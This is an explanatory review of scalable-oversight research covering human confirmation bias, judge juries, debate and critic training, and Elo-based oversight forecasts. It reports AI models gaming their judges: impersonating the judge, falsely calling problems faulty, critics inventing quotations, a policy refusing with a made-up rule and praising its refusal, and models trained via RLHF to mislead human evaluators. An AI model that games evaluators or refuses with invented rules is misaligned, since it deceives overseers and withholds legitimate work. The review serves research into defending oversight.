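In most debate experiments, the judge doesn't know which answer the AI system would give if asked directly. In ordinary use, she sees that answer first and may then look for reasons to believe it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people knew that a model was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question GPT-3.5, which answered three of the four correctly. The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by copying the model's answers.

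When the model's answer was wrong, 72 of the 192 participants (38%) still got the question right. The overall figures imply that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers, which lowered their overall accuracy because right answers were three times as common as wrong ones. For training, their verdicts might still be more useful than copying the model's answers, which would mean accepting every wrong one.

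Recchia and colleagues looked at how the 72 participants had succeeded. In 20 cases, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, despite having given the wrong one earlier. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Looking for contradictions works on a confused model, but it would fail on one that could keep a false story consistent.

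Half of the participants in Recchia and colleagues' study first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but a test of whether they improved more found no clear benefit. The arguments did make people more accurate when the model was wrong, and did not clearly make them less accurate when it was right. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Kenton and colleagues found a similar improvement with AI judges, but those judges also rejected more right answers.

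More time and effort didn't solve the problem. In the second study, 106 paid freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. The research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

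These results cast doubt on earlier, more hopeful evidence. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on factual questions if they exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy helps only while people know things the model doesn't, so its benefit shrinks as models improve.

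A 2024 review of 106 experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found the same pattern in other tasks that people and AI did together. The combination usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. An overseer is in the latter situation when the system is more able than she is, and her involvement can lower average accuracy even when she catches errors that nobody else would have caught.

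### Juries

Using several judges could protect against systematic errors if the judges have different weaknesses. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata made a theoretical case for juries in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (June 2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the three argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries could reduce this risk but adding judges with the same bias would not.

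The earlier example shows how much diversity among judges could help. When a trick lowered all five judges' accuracy from 90% to 30%, the majority was right 16% of the time. If the same trick misleads only one judge and the others stay at 90%, the majority is right 96% of the time. If it misleads three, the majority is right 57% of the time. A debater facing a diverse jury would need a trick that works on most of the judges, or several tricks in one argument.

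Carro and colleagues combined individual people's verdicts into jury verdicts. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These were the largest gains in the study, partly because the juries started low. Individual judges were right slightly less than half the time before the debate, and voting makes such a group less accurate than its average member. After the debate, the simple majority was only about one percentage point more accurate than the average individual.

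Discussion did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Accuracy among people who deliberated with two AI models rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. AISI had listed discussion among judges as a promising question to study, partly because an earlier experiment had found large benefits from it.

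Discussion sometimes made juries of AI models less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. Even when consensus wasn't required, minority judges who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong (26% compared with 18%), despite having been more confident. The majority's influence evidently came more from its size than from its arguments.

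Panels of different models did better. In groups of seven, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven Claude copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the mixed panels, judges in the minority changed their minds more often when they were wrong than when they were right. But the judges in these panels also had different demographic profiles, so the improvement may not have come from using different models. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference to its final accuracy.

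Different models can make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models at judging whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time. The gain was this small because the best models shared most of their mistakes. If three judges were each right 88% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 96% of the time.

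Agreement between judges is weak evidence unless they tend to err in different ways. *When consensus acquits* discusses a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish high court, that acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. The rule can make sense if someone may have captured the whole court, because when judges reason separately, at least one usually dissents. Unanimity deserves similar suspicion when the jurors are copies of one model, or when they are humans who have all heard the same skilled argument.

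The case for juries most directly supports having diverse jurors vote independently, but the experiments so far have not tested this. Carro and colleagues had diverse panels of models discuss their verdicts instead. Their debaters also argued for fixed statements that the researchers had written, whereas a dishonest system could search for the claims and arguments that most of its jurors would get wrong. No one has yet measured how well a diverse jury holds up against that.

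## Training a model against a weaker judge

Training a policy on thousands of a judge's verdicts amounts to a search for arguments that the judge gets wrong, even if nobody intends it. If the judge tends to accept wrong answers that sound confident, the policy will learn to sound confident.

### What a judge's approval is worth

Suppose a policy gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The judge accepts 540 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so 87% of the accepted answers are right. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing without changing the policy's accuracy, the judge might accept 80% of them. It would then accept 320 wrong answers and still accept 540 right ones, so only 63% of the accepted answers would be right.

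A developer who looked only at the verdicts would see approval rise from 62% to 86% and might conclude that the policy had improved. But the reward for being right has nearly disappeared. The judge was 70 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one before training, and is only 10 points more likely afterwards, so further training mostly reinforces other features that win the judge's approval.

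Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses the same arithmetic to work out how far approval can exceed accuracy:

approval − accuracy = (share wrong × share of wrong answers accepted) − (share right × share of right answers rejected)

In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.26. The difference can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, because the most a judge can do is accept all of them. A policy that is right 95% of the time can inflate its approval by at most 5 percentage points, while one that is right 20% of the time can inflate it by up to 80. Judge hacking is therefore a bigger danger on tasks that the policy often gets wrong.

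Zhou tested this on school mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, a small model that judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts. To keep its accuracy low, Zhou made it answer without working through the problem first. The model's approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the model could reason before answering, accuracy started at 84%, and approval ended only about 9 points above accuracy.

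Training also made the policy's wrong answers more convincing to judges that had played no part in it. A model with 14 billion parameters accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. A panel of three models from different companies, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, went from 44% to 65%. The panel's members voted independently but accepted many of the same plausible mistakes.

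### Training on human approval

Most developers first met this problem with human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will approve of, and use its scores as the reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models this way to answer questions about long texts. They also trained one to write programs, rewarding it for passing the two easiest tests because people checking programs tend to write simple tests. Forty-five people then checked answers and programs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question, with the text in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run.

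Evaluators' approval of the model's answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while the answers' accuracy barely changed. On the text questions, evaluators accepted 41–47% of the wrong answers before training and 65–70% afterwards. For faulty programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%. The evaluators checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

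But the experiments on texts had a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward model was never given the text. The policy was given too little of it to work out the right answer to 86–88% of the questions, so training could reward little except answers that sounded right.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments with a newer model and gave both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no hacking. They also saw none when they kept the newer model but shortened the texts again, so the missing text alone can't explain the original hacking. They did not repeat the tests on people. The original results still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained to satisfy a poorly informed judge, but they are weak evidence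 of how often this happens when the reward model has the information it needs.

### Training models to debate

An opponent could make the judge's mistakes harder to exploit during training. Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), using questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. They had a small Llama model debate copies of itself and rewarded it for raising the judge's confidence in its side. For comparison, they trained a consultant in the same way.

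The debater and the consultant both became more persuasive. By the end of training, the debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points as the debater improved, although the training did not use the correct answers. The judge's accuracy did not clearly change as the consultant improved.

After training, the debater quoted about twice as much of the story as before, while the consultant quoted 70% less and repeated itself more. A second judge, not used in training, ranked the debaters in almost the same order as the first. The two judges agreed much less about the consultants, apparently because the consultant had learned what persuaded the first judge in particular.

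Debate improved the judge's accuracy mostly by showing it arguments for both answers, and rebuttal added little. The judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant, 75% of the time when it read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 77% of the time after debates.

The judge in these experiments was a version of GPT-4-Turbo, a more capable model than the debaters. It was weaker only because it couldn't read the story, so the results don't show whether training works with a less capable judge.

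### A critic during training

Google DeepMind ran that test on competition mathematics in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback), the policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge solved 66.7% of a set of new problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

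The policy wrote a solution as proposer and attacked it as critic. The judge read both and gave eight separate verdicts. If six of the eight accepted the solution, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers trained both roles together and kept the judge fixed. For comparison, they also trained the policy with the judge alone and with the true answers. The runs with a judge used the true answers only to measure the results.

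To follow the judge's reliability, the researchers tracked how closely its verdicts correlated with the truth. Let A and B be the numbers of right answers the judge accepts and rejects, and C and D the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. The correlation is

(A × D − B × C) / √((A + C)(A + B)(C + D)(B + D))

A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts carry no information scores 0. In the earlier example, the judge's score falls from 0.71 to 0.14 when it starts accepting 80% of wrong answers.

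Without a critic, the correlation between the judge's assessments and the truth fell steadily during training. The judge's approval kept rising, while the policy's accuracy on new problems peaked and then declined. With a critic, the correlation lasted much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
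| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. Training with the judge alone still brought the policy about 6 points above the judge's own level, so a weaker judge can train a stronger model, at least for a while.

The higher peak in accuracy matters less than what happened after it. A developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, because the judge's approval is still rising. If accuracy then falls, the developer will probably train for too long. Elasky and colleagues could not have seen this benefit because they didn't train their debaters, and it only appears as the policy learns.

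The runs with and without a critic aren't perfectly comparable. With a critic, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower learning might explain some of the delay in hacking. It would not obviously explain the higher peak, but that result rests on three runs without a critic and four with one. The statistics also treat several answers to the same problem as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

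#### How the policy won approval

Without a critic, the policy learned to impersonate the judge or the critic in its answers. About 90% of its answers did this when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The policy also used authoritative language and sometimes claimed the problem was faulty. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the late-stage policy still took shortcuts and occasionally claimed the problem was faulty, but it didn't impersonate anyone.

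A judge's weaknesses may be easier for a policy to learn than mathematics. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy that learned from true answers did noticeably worse on new problems, while the policy that learned from the judge lost less of its ability to win approval. The researchers suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy that can fool the judge on even a few problems might learn a habit from them that it uses everywhere.

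Other attempts to help the judge failed. The policy hacked the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it assessed one. Making the policy write its solution in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and the hacking eventually became worse.

The researchers also told the policy to give wrong answers, to see whether training would overcome the instruction. It did, with and without a critic, and peak accuracy was similar to the ordinary runs. Right answers were evidently an easier way to win than wrong ones. This is a mild test, because a policy that had learned to mislead during earlier training might be harder to change than one following an instruction.

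#### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The policy hacked this judge much faster. A critic slowed the hacking, and letting the proposer answer the critic slowed it further. With this rebuttal, the policy came close to the accuracy it had reached with the ordinary judge and a critic. In preliminary tests with the ordinary judge, a rebuttal had not helped.

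The critic often bluffed in front of the weakened judge, making up quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. The judge was easily swayed until the proposer could reply, and then it paid more attention to the mathematics. A weak judge may therefore need a longer debate, partly to protect it from the critic.

The weakened judge with a rebuttal started with a lower correlation with the truth than the ordinary judge with a critic, but the correlation declined at about the same rate in both cases. The researchers suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more for maintaining accuracy than how good it is at the start, although a worse judge also slows learning.

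### Critics that hack the judge

All these results depended on limiting how much the critic could write. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was swayed by length. The policy's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers think that hacking by the critic is probably the normal result of debate training with current models unless developers restrict the critic.

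A 150-word limit is too short to explain some mistakes, and it addresses only one of the judge's weaknesses. Even with a limit, the critic used bold type and emphatic language, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was right. It behaved the same way in runs where it was instructed to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, because its reward came only from the judge's rejections.

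In a summary of the study, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers argue that a dishonest critic can be acceptable because a developer would use only the proposer's first answer from the debate. The critic therefore matters only for what it teaches the proposer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth.

A 2026 experiment by another team shows that a proposer can improve while the critic misleads the judge. The debaters were copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was a Llama model with 8 billion. Training with a critic made the proposer more accurate at competition mathematics than training with the judge alone, though less accurate than training with the true answers. But the critic learned to harshly condemn every solution. In a longer version of the debate, it first agreed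 with the proposer and then attacked in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers, yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising.

Suppose, for example, that the critic's attacks reduce the judge's acceptance of right answers from 90% to 30% and of wrong ones from 20% to 5%. Most right answers go unrewarded, but a right answer is still six times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one. Training compares several answers to the same question, so the policy still learns to prefer right ones. If the critic gets the judge to reject every answer, right and wrong answers get the same reward and the policy has nothing to learn from. That may be why accuracy collapsed in the Google DeepMind runs without a word limit.

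The other team reported one run of each kind. Its policy could solve most of the problems at the start, so the team limited the policy's reasoning to leave room for improvement. Google DeepMind's problems were harder for its policy, which may explain some of the difference in results.

It's also unclear whether the critic needs training. In Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, a critic that didn't train alongside the proposer brought no benefit over the judge alone. But in a separate experiment, which imitated training by selecting the best of many drafts, improving the critic added little to what a fixed critic achieved. If a fixed critic is enough, developers could avoid much of the hacking by critics.

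### The judge's quality or the skill gap?

A weakened judge is easier to hack, but weakening it both lowers its quality and widens the skill gap between policy and judge. Google DeepMind's experiment therefore can't show which of the two matters. Engels and colleagues also relied on the idea that the gap matters when they fitted their oversight curves.

Wang tried to separate the two explanations in October 2026 by training two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against different combinations of eight judges. If the gap determines how long a judge stays reliable during training, a judge with a larger lead over its policy should stay reliable at least as long as one with a smaller lead. If the judge's own quality determines this, the better judge should stay reliable longer, whatever the policy.

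To compare judges that started with different error rates, Wang divided the increase in each judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by the largest increase possible. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers before the policy is trained and 60% afterward, the rate has risen by 40 percentage points out of a possible 80, so the score is 0.5. A score of 1 means that the judge accepts every wrong answer after the policy is trained.

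Before running most of the experiments, Wang chose two comparisons in which the weaker judge had the larger lead. All three judges came from the same Qwen family.

| Policy and judge (parameters) | Judge's size relative to the policy | Training steps until the score reached 0.5 | Average score in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, 3 billion | 6.3 times | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 billion, 7 billion | 4.9 times | 90 | 0.41 |
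| 0.5 billion, 1.5 billion | 3.1 times | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 billion, 3 billion | 2.0 times | 37 | 0.65 |

The first two rows form one comparison and the last two form another, and both contradict the gap explanation. The policy hacked the judge that had the larger lead about 3.5 times sooner in the first comparison and about twice as soon in the second. The results were similar when Wang measured the lead by skill at the task instead of by size.

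Across all 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up less deeply fooled (rank correlation of −0.69). Within each model family, the larger judge was also less deeply fooled, but size didn't predict the result across families. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached scores of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 against the same policy.

Changing only the policy, the most direct test of the gap, had no consistent effect. The larger policy brought the 7-billion-parameter judge to a score of 0.5 sooner than the smaller policy did, but it was no faster to reach 0.3. It brought the 3-billion-parameter judge to 0.3 more slowly than the smaller policy did.

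An answer that fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge suggests why the policy's ability might matter so little. The problem was to find how many pictures three people had drawn in total. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then added them up to 31 instead of 41. Making such a mistake takes no skill, and training only has to make the policy produce more of the mistakes that the judge overlooks.

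However, Wang's evidence is too limited to rule out the gap explanation. Twelve pairings are too few to formally separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap, and each pairing had only two to four runs. The models were small, the judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning, and the task was school mathematics.

Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The policy fooled both this judge and a larger one of similar quality almost completely. The results therefore provide little evidence about judges that are far less able than their policies. A policy that is much more able than its judge might find mistakes that a weaker policy never would, such as a subtle flaw in a long proof.

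The judges' errors limited how much training improved accuracy. Training with the true answers raised the larger policy's accuracy on unseen problems by 5.4 points, whereas none of the 12 pairings with a judge raised average accuracy by more than 3.7 points at any stage.

### Judges that reason

Wang's judges gave verdicts without reasoning first, so a judge that does reason first might be harder to hack. In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests that have no answer key, such as writing an essay. They used the scores of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate those scores, then trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges.

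The policies learned to exploit every judge that didn't reason. Larger judges took longer to exploit, and policies trained against them reached higher peak quality, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, eventually gave top scores to answers that gpt-oss-120b rated poorly. Policies trained against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters kept earning higher scores from gpt-oss-120b.

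When the researchers read the answers, they found that this success was only apparent. One policy had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented rule that prohibited it, and praise its own refusal. This fooled both gpt-oss-120b and the judge the policy trained against. Warning gpt-oss-120b about the trick in its instructions didn't help.

On a public creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, the same policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Both judges it fooled were far more capable than the policy, and it had never trained against either. Evidently, a judge can be much more capable than a policy and still be unreliable once the policy has found a weakness.

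These results also show that testing a judge before training is a poor guide to what happens during training. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet the policies trained against the two judges turned out very differently. The reasoning judges had learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, and reasoning judges trained without it were hacked in the usual way. This is possibly because a judge that copies another's reasoning also copies its blind spots, so a policy that fools one will fool both.

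Making the judge solve the problem itself worked much better in mathematics. Zhou first told the judge to recompute the answer and compare it with the policy's, but the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, it accepted only 1.2%. When this method supplied the reward, the policy did not learn to fool the judge.

But the defence depends on the judge's ability. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can accept a wrong one only when it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed its error rate. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of these problems when it could reason, while the policy had to answer without reasoning. A truly weaker judge would reject correct answers it couldn't find itself. Google DeepMind's judge, for example, would reject correct answers to about a third of the problems. A policy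 trained this way would get no reward for solving a problem that its judge gets wrong.

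## From the size of the gap to the chance of successful oversight

A developer who wants one model to oversee a stronger one needs to know how likely the oversight is to succeed at a given skill gap. Engels and colleagues tried to estimate this in 2025 by treating oversight as a game between the two models. They measured how often overseers of different strengths won, fitted lines to the results, and used them to predict how overseers would do against much stronger systems.

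### Two ratings for each model

The experiment used 15 language models and four games. Each model played as the overseer against every model, including itself, as the overseen system, which yields up to 225 win rates per game. From these, Engels and colleagues calculated two Elo ratings for each model in each game, one for overseeing and one for defeating oversight, because a model may be good at spotting lies but bad at telling them. The overseer's chance of winning depends on the difference between its rating for overseeing and the system's rating for defeating oversight.

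The researchers used each model's Chatbot Arena rating as a common measure of general ability, so a general gap of 400 points is a difference in Arena ratings, not in skill at the game.

### From general ability to skill at a game

Engels and colleagues assume that skill at any game depends on general ability in much the same way. Below some level of ability, g₁, a model can't really play, like a toddler at a chessboard, and small improvements make no difference. Above a higher level, g₂, it already plays as well as the game allows, like an adult at noughts and crosses. Between the two levels, its game rating rises in a straight line:

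game rating = E₁, if g is at most g₁

game rating = E₁ + m(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂

game rating = E₂, if g is at least g₂

Here g is the model's general rating, and E₁ and E₂ are its lowest and highest possible ratings in the game. The slope, m, is how many points the model's game rating rises for each extra point of general rating.

The researchers first tried this on a counting game. Two players take turns counting up from 1, saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then ending later turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. Models wrote programs to play the game, and the ratings showed all three stretches. Weak models often broke the rules, stronger ones gradually improved, and the strongest played perfectly, so extra ability could not improve their play.

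Each oversight game has two such lines, one for overseers and one for the systems they oversee. Their slopes determine how the overseer's chance of winning changes as models improve. Suppose overseers gain 1 game point per general point, systems gain only 0.5, and the two are evenly matched when both have a general rating of 1200. A system at 1600 is then 200 game points ahead of an overseer at 1200, and the overseer wins 24% of the time. If both improve by 400 general points, the general gap is still 400, but the overseer gains 400 game points and the system only 200, so the overseer wins 50% of the time.

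If the slopes were swapped, the first overseer would win 9% of the time and the second only 3%. A developer should therefore hope for a steep line for overseers and a shallow one for systems. A higher starting point for the overseer's line also helps, because the overseer then wins more often at equal ability.

### Mafia and debate

In this version of the party game Mafia, one player secretly belongs to the Mafia and five villagers try to identify that player. The Mafia player eliminates a villager each night. By day, the surviving players talk and then vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia player, and the Mafia player wins if only one villager is left. The villagers count as the overseer.

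Engels and colleagues found that the Mafia's and the villagers' ratings both rose roughly in a straight line with general ability. The villagers' rating rose faster, so extra ability evidently helped more with detecting deception than with deceiving. But they tried only one set-up, and the slopes might be different with two Mafia players who could back each other up.

In the debate game, two debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge then chose one of the answers. The judge counts as the overseer, so the debaters' side wins when the judge chooses wrongly. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, judges with greater general ability did better, while the debaters' ability made hardly any difference. The pattern was similar on questions about a hidden story and, less clearly, on logic questions. On a fourth set, of yes-or-no questions, even the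 judge's ability mattered little.

Engels and colleagues find the debaters' flat line promising because it suggests that a good judge might stay reliable against extremely persuasive models. But stronger models may still argue better. The same model argued both sides, so any extra skill helped the honest side as well as the dishonest one, and the two effects may have cancelled out. The result therefore gives little evidence about a persuader without an opponent, or about a dishonest debater that is more skilled than the honest one.

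### Success at a gap of 400 points

The researchers then used the fitted lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 general points stronger. The other two games are Backdoor Code, about hidden flaws in programs, and Wargames, a simulated escape from a company.

| Game | Estimated chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
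| Wargames | 9.4% |

The estimated success rate for debate is less than two percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin between two answers, although debate seems far ahead of the others. By this measure, a judge facing debaters 400 points stronger contributes almost nothing, and a developer who trained a model on such verdicts would be rewarding it nearly at random.

The Mafia figure also looks different beside a suitable baseline. Suppose the players eliminated somebody by drawing lots each day. If the game opens by day, the villagers have a 1 in 6 chance of eliminating the Mafia in the first draw. If they miss, four players remain after the night, and they have a 1 in 4 chance in the second draw. A second miss loses the game. Their total chance is

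1/6 + (5/6 × 1/4) = 37.5%

If the game opens at night, villagers who vote at random win about 47% of the time, so villagers who win only 13.5% of the time would do much better to ignore everything anyone said. Perhaps a system that much stronger can steer the vote towards innocent players most of the time. Or the line may be wrong at so large a gap, since sensible villagers would at some point stop listening. Either way, the four percentages can't be ranked against each other, because guessing succeeds more often in some games than in others.

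### Crossing a large gap in small steps

If the gap between a trusted model and the system a developer wants to oversee is too large, the developer could split it into several smaller ones. The trusted model first oversees a slightly stronger model. If that works, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on until the chain reaches the target system. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

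The arithmetic is simplest when both slopes are 1. Let A be the general gap between the first overseer and the final system, and D the final system's lead over that overseer in the game itself. With n equal steps,

P(all steps succeed) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D − A + A/n) / 400))]ⁿ

The term D − A is the lead the system would have over an overseer of equal general ability, because with a slope of 1, closing the general gap of A points reduces the system's lead by A points. The term A/n adds back the part of the general gap that remains in each step.

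Suppose the general gap is 800 points and the first overseer has a game disadvantage of 200. At equal ability, the system's lead is 200 − 800 = −600, so the overseer is 600 points ahead.

| Steps | General gap in each step | System's lead in each game | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 24.0% | 24% |
| 2 | 400 | −200 | 76.0% | 58% |
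| 4 | 200 | −400 | 90.9% | 68% |
| 8 | 100 | −500 | 94.7% | 65% |

Using two steps helps greatly because each overseer is then more likely than not to win its game. Eight steps do slightly worse than four, because going from four to eight doubles the number of steps that can fail but raises the chance of success at each step by less than four percentage points. However small the steps become, that chance can't exceed 97%, which is what a 600-point lead gives.

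If the first overseer is 1,000 points behind in the game and the general gap is still 800, the system would lead by 200 points even if their general ability were equal. A single step succeeds 0.3% of the time. With two steps, the system's lead in each game falls to 600 points and each step succeeds 3.1% of the time, but both succeed only 0.1% of the time.

Odds show why the two cases come out so differently. Let x be the odds that a system beats an equally able overseer, and r the factor by which half the general gap multiplies those odds. The overseer's chance is 1/(1 + xr²) in one step and 1/(1 + xr)² in two. Multiplying out, two steps are better only if

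r(1 − x) > 2

If the system is the favourite at equal ability, x is above 1 and the left side is negative, so splitting the gap in two can't help, no matter how large it is. Splitting it into three or more steps can't help either. If the overseer is the favourite, splitting helps once the gap is large enough. In the first example, x is about 0.03, so two steps beat one for any general gap above roughly 250 points.

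Engels and colleagues point out that, under the formula, a larger general gap makes oversight easier if the game disadvantage stays fixed. With a game disadvantage of 200 points, the best chain succeeds 68% of the time when the general gap is 800 points, but only 25% when it is 400. A system that needs 800 extra points of general ability to gain a 200-point lead must be bad at this game for its ability, and the intermediate overseers benefit from that. In a given game, a more able system will normally have a larger lead as well, so the result doesn't mean that more able systems are easier to oversee.

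Dividing the gap into smaller steps doesn't make oversight reliable in the experiment's four games. The estimates for a 400-point gap already assume the best number of steps, and Engels and colleagues report that success falls quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. In debate, if the debaters' ability hardly affects the verdict, the first judge's task is nearly as hard with a small first step as with one big step.

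Even a 68% chance of success would be poor for anything important. Engels and colleagues compare their estimates with the limit for American nuclear reactors of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. An overseer would need to be 1,600 rating points ahead of the system it oversees to fail in only 1 in 10,000 games. Developers would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of systems. If each repetition had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would exceed 50% by the 69th repetition.

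### Is a chat rating a measure of ability?

All the predictions start from Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of about 1.8 million such votes, counts a vote that both answers are bad as a tie, which gives each model half a win. Ratings calculated this way show which answers people preferred, but not whether the answers were good. Some models did worse at the counting game than their general ratings predicted, and Engels and colleagues suspect that people simply liked how these models wrote.

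A single number may also be too few to describe a model's skill. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Ruan and colleagues that summarises each model's test results as three separate abilities. These abilities predicted scores on other tests better than the model's size or the computing power used to train it did. A model could improve a lot in one of the three without improving in the one that matters for oversight.

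*SocialGym* (2026) rated models on social games and found that the gaps between them varied with the type of game. In games where everyone has the same information, GPT-4o's rating was only 65 points above that of the tiny Qwen3-1.7B. In games with hidden roles, such as Mafia, its lead was 258 points. In two economic games, nine of the ten models were within 64 points of each other, and Qwen3-1.7B came second. These results support fitting a separate slope for each game, as Engels and colleagues did, but they also mean that a slope from Mafia can't be assumed to apply to an oversight task that nobody has measured. In a different kind of monitoring test, *The Oversight Gap* (2026) detected no link between nine models' general capability and how far they fell short of the best possible monitor, though with so few models it could only have detected a strong link.

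### Do rating points add up?

The chain calculation also assumes that gaps in Elo ratings add up. If C is 400 points better than B, and B is 400 points better than A, then C should be 800 points better than A, but this isn't guaranteed. If three people play rock-paper-scissors, and one always chooses rock, one paper and one scissors, they would all get the same rating. That predicts even contests between them, but the winner of every contest would be certain.

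Chess programs can break the rule too. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026), the program Stockfish played against itself at different strength settings. The 2000 setting won all 200 of its games against the lowest setting. The 2500 setting beat the 2000 setting by a margin worth about 470 points, so it should have done at least as well against the lowest setting. But it lost 18 of 400 games to that setting, and its measured lead was about 474 points, not the 1,150 implied by the settings' labels. Adding the two smaller gaps together would therefore have badly overestimated the large one. The study did not find the cause, and a deliberately weakened chess program may behave unlike a language model.

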